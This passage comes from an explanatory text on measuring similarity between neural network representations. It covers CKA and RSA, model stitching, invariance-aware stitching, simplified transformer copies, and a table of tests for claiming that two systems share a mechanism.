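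If the score is 1, each representation supports any task that the other supports. To use $Y$'s readout on $X$, one applies the map from $X$ to $Y$ and then the readout. The proof requires the allowed family to contain such combinations. Two representations can support the same task without scoring 1. For example, two networks can both recognise colour perfectly although only one retains texture, and no map can reconstruct the texture from the other network's representation.

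This guarantee is consistent with the cases in which CKA was close to 1 although one system lacked task information, because CKA is only a proxy for the reconstruction score and the theorem requires perfect reconstruction. When the paper compared similarity scores with the reconstruction score, allowing rotation and scaling, across layers of fully connected networks, $R^2$ was 0.94 for CKA and 0.91 for RSA. Such a close relation over many ordinary pairs doesn't rule out exceptions. In the example where two systems share a shape feature three times as strong as their other feature, CKA is 0.988, while the best affine map explains 90% of the variance. The missing 10% contains all of the first system's colour information. If shape were ten times as strong, reconstruction would reach 99%, and the second system would still have no colour information.

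The guarantee also holds only for the distribution of inputs on which the reconstruction works. When colour and texture always coincide, each system can be perfectly reconstructed from the other, and either can be used to answer questions about colour on those stimuli. Once a stimulus set separates colour from texture, the reconstruction fails and the two systems can no longer both be used to answer those questions.

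Tasks that require finer distinctions are stricter tests of whether networks function alike. The researchers took networks trained on the 100 categories of CIFAR-100 and measured how well one network's layers could replace another's, first for those categories and then for the 20 broader groups that contain them. The replacement worked at least as well for the broad groups, with rare exceptions that the researchers attribute to noise in training the maps between networks. Two networks that agree on broad distinctions, such as animals versus vehicles, therefore may not agree on finer ones, such as breeds of dog.

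### Stitching one network to another

The replacement method is called stitching. Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021), in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, split two trained networks at the same layer and join the lower part of the first to the upper part of the second. If $R_A$ is the lower part of network A and $T_B$ is the upper part of network B, the stitched network computes

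$$F(x)=T_B\bigl(M(R_A(x))\bigr)$$

where $M$ is a simple map, usually affine. Both networks stay frozen, and the researchers fit only $M$. They can choose it so that A's responses resemble B's as closely as possible, or train it so that the stitched network performs well.

Csiszárik and colleagues used a linear map to connect the lower part of one ResNet-20 to the upper part of another trained from different initial weights. When they trained the map for performance, the stitched network nearly matched the original accuracy at most layers, and still reached 80% in the worst case, just after the first convolutional layer. Fitting the map to match the responses directly did worse and failed badly at some layers, even though a different linear map between the same two parts worked. The closest match in overall geometry therefore doesn't always preserve the information the next layers need. They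 also report that CKA doesn't necessarily indicate how well a stitched network will perform, and that stitched networks that perform well can differ in CKA.

Stitching tests whether the second network's own later layers, rather than a new linear classifier, can use the first network's responses. Stitching must work in both directions to show that two layers contain the same task information. For example, an early layer can usually replace a later one because the layers between them already compute the required map, but the later layer may have lost information that the early one still contains.

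But good performance after stitching doesn't show that the networks use the same features. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg, 2026) reports that Smith and colleagues showed in 2025 that networks trained to rely on different visual cues can be stitched together. Suppose that every round object in the training set is red and every square one is green. Network A detects colour and network B detects shape. The map $M$ can convert A's response to red into B's response to round. The stitched network then classifies every object in the set correctly, because the map has learned a link between colour and shape that holds there, but it would classify a green ball as square.

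Athanasiadis and colleagues look for such exceptions automatically. They start from random noise and adjust it until network A responds to it almost exactly as it does to a real image. If A responds only to colour, the result may have the right colour and any shape. They then fit the map on these generated images, using B's own responses to them as the target wherever the fitting method allows. If A responds identically to a red ball and a red box but B doesn't, no map from A's responses can predict both of B's. They report that this avoids the misleading agreement between networks that rely on different cues. They also find that networks trained to resist adversarial changes are less similar to ordinary networks than earlier stitching results suggested. In 2022, Jones and colleagues similarly computed CKA on images generated in this way, so their stimulus set depended on which image changes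 leave one network's responses nearly unchanged.

Stitching replaces a whole layer, whereas an intervention can change a single feature. For example, Lampinen and colleagues flipped one of a network's outputs by shifting its responses along the direction of the corresponding feature. To compare two networks, a researcher could find the direction for colour in each, make the same change in both, and check whether their outputs change in the same way. If only one network's output changes, the other may represent colour without using it, at least along that direction. The test applies only to features the researcher has thought of.

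### Simplified copies on new data

A simplified copy of a network is a useful test case because the researcher knows exactly what the copy lacks. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on controlled tasks, including matching brackets and completing computer code. They then simplified the internal representations, for example by keeping only the largest components or replacing similar responses with a single one. The simplified versions matched the originals more closely on data like the training set than on tests of systematic generalisation. On the new cases, the simplified version sometimes failed where the original succeeded, and sometimes did better than the original.

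CKA could be high despite such a difference because rare features have little variance. If a copy lacks only a yes-or-no feature present in 1% of the stimuli, its CKA with the original can stay close to 1. If half of the new stimuli have the feature, its variance is about 25 times as large, and the copy may fail on half of the data. A new sample from the original collection would contain the feature just as rarely, so only a deliberate change in the stimuli is likely to reveal what the copy lacks.

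### From a high score to shared computation

The claim that two systems extract and use the same features needs several premises besides a high score. Each premise can fail while the others hold, and different tests bear on them:

| Premise | Tests that bear on it |
|---|---|
| Unrelated systems would score lower on these stimuli. | Shuffle the pairing of stimuli, or use debiased CKA. |
| The systems agree on the features that matter for the output, even those with little variance. | Score dimensions separately, or train a probe for each feature. |
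| The same features of the input produce the geometry in both systems. | Vary the suspected features independently, or generate images that one system can't tell apart. |
| The agreement extends beyond the stimuli tested. | Compute the score on new samples and on deliberately different stimuli. |
| Each system uses the shared features to produce its output. | Intervene on a feature and observe the output. Stitching in both directions gives weaker support. |
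| Systems that compute differently would seldom score as high. | Apply the same measure and stimuli to systems with known differences. |

Two kinds of failure cannot be detected from the similarity score alone. The synthetic data that Cloos and colleagues optimised could pass a shuffling test with a CKA close to 1 and still lack task information. The networks of Dujmović and colleagues that relied on a planted patch matched the geometry of monkey cortex, but they did so using a feature that the animals never saw.

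A high similarity score is stronger evidence of a shared mechanism when systems with different mechanisms rarely score high. Suppose, with invented figures, that 90% of pairs with the same mechanism score above 0.8 on some stimulus set, and so do 60% of pairs with different mechanisms. A score above 0.8 then multiplies the odds of a shared mechanism by only 1.5, which would raise a 50% probability to 60%. On a set where only 5% of the pairs with different mechanisms score that high, the same result multiplies the odds by 18 and raises the probability from 50% to about 95%. Before recording from a brain, researchers can estimate these percentages for artificial networks by scoring pairs with known mechanisms on the stimuli they plan to use. The estimates apply to the brain only if its mechanism resembles one of those they tested.
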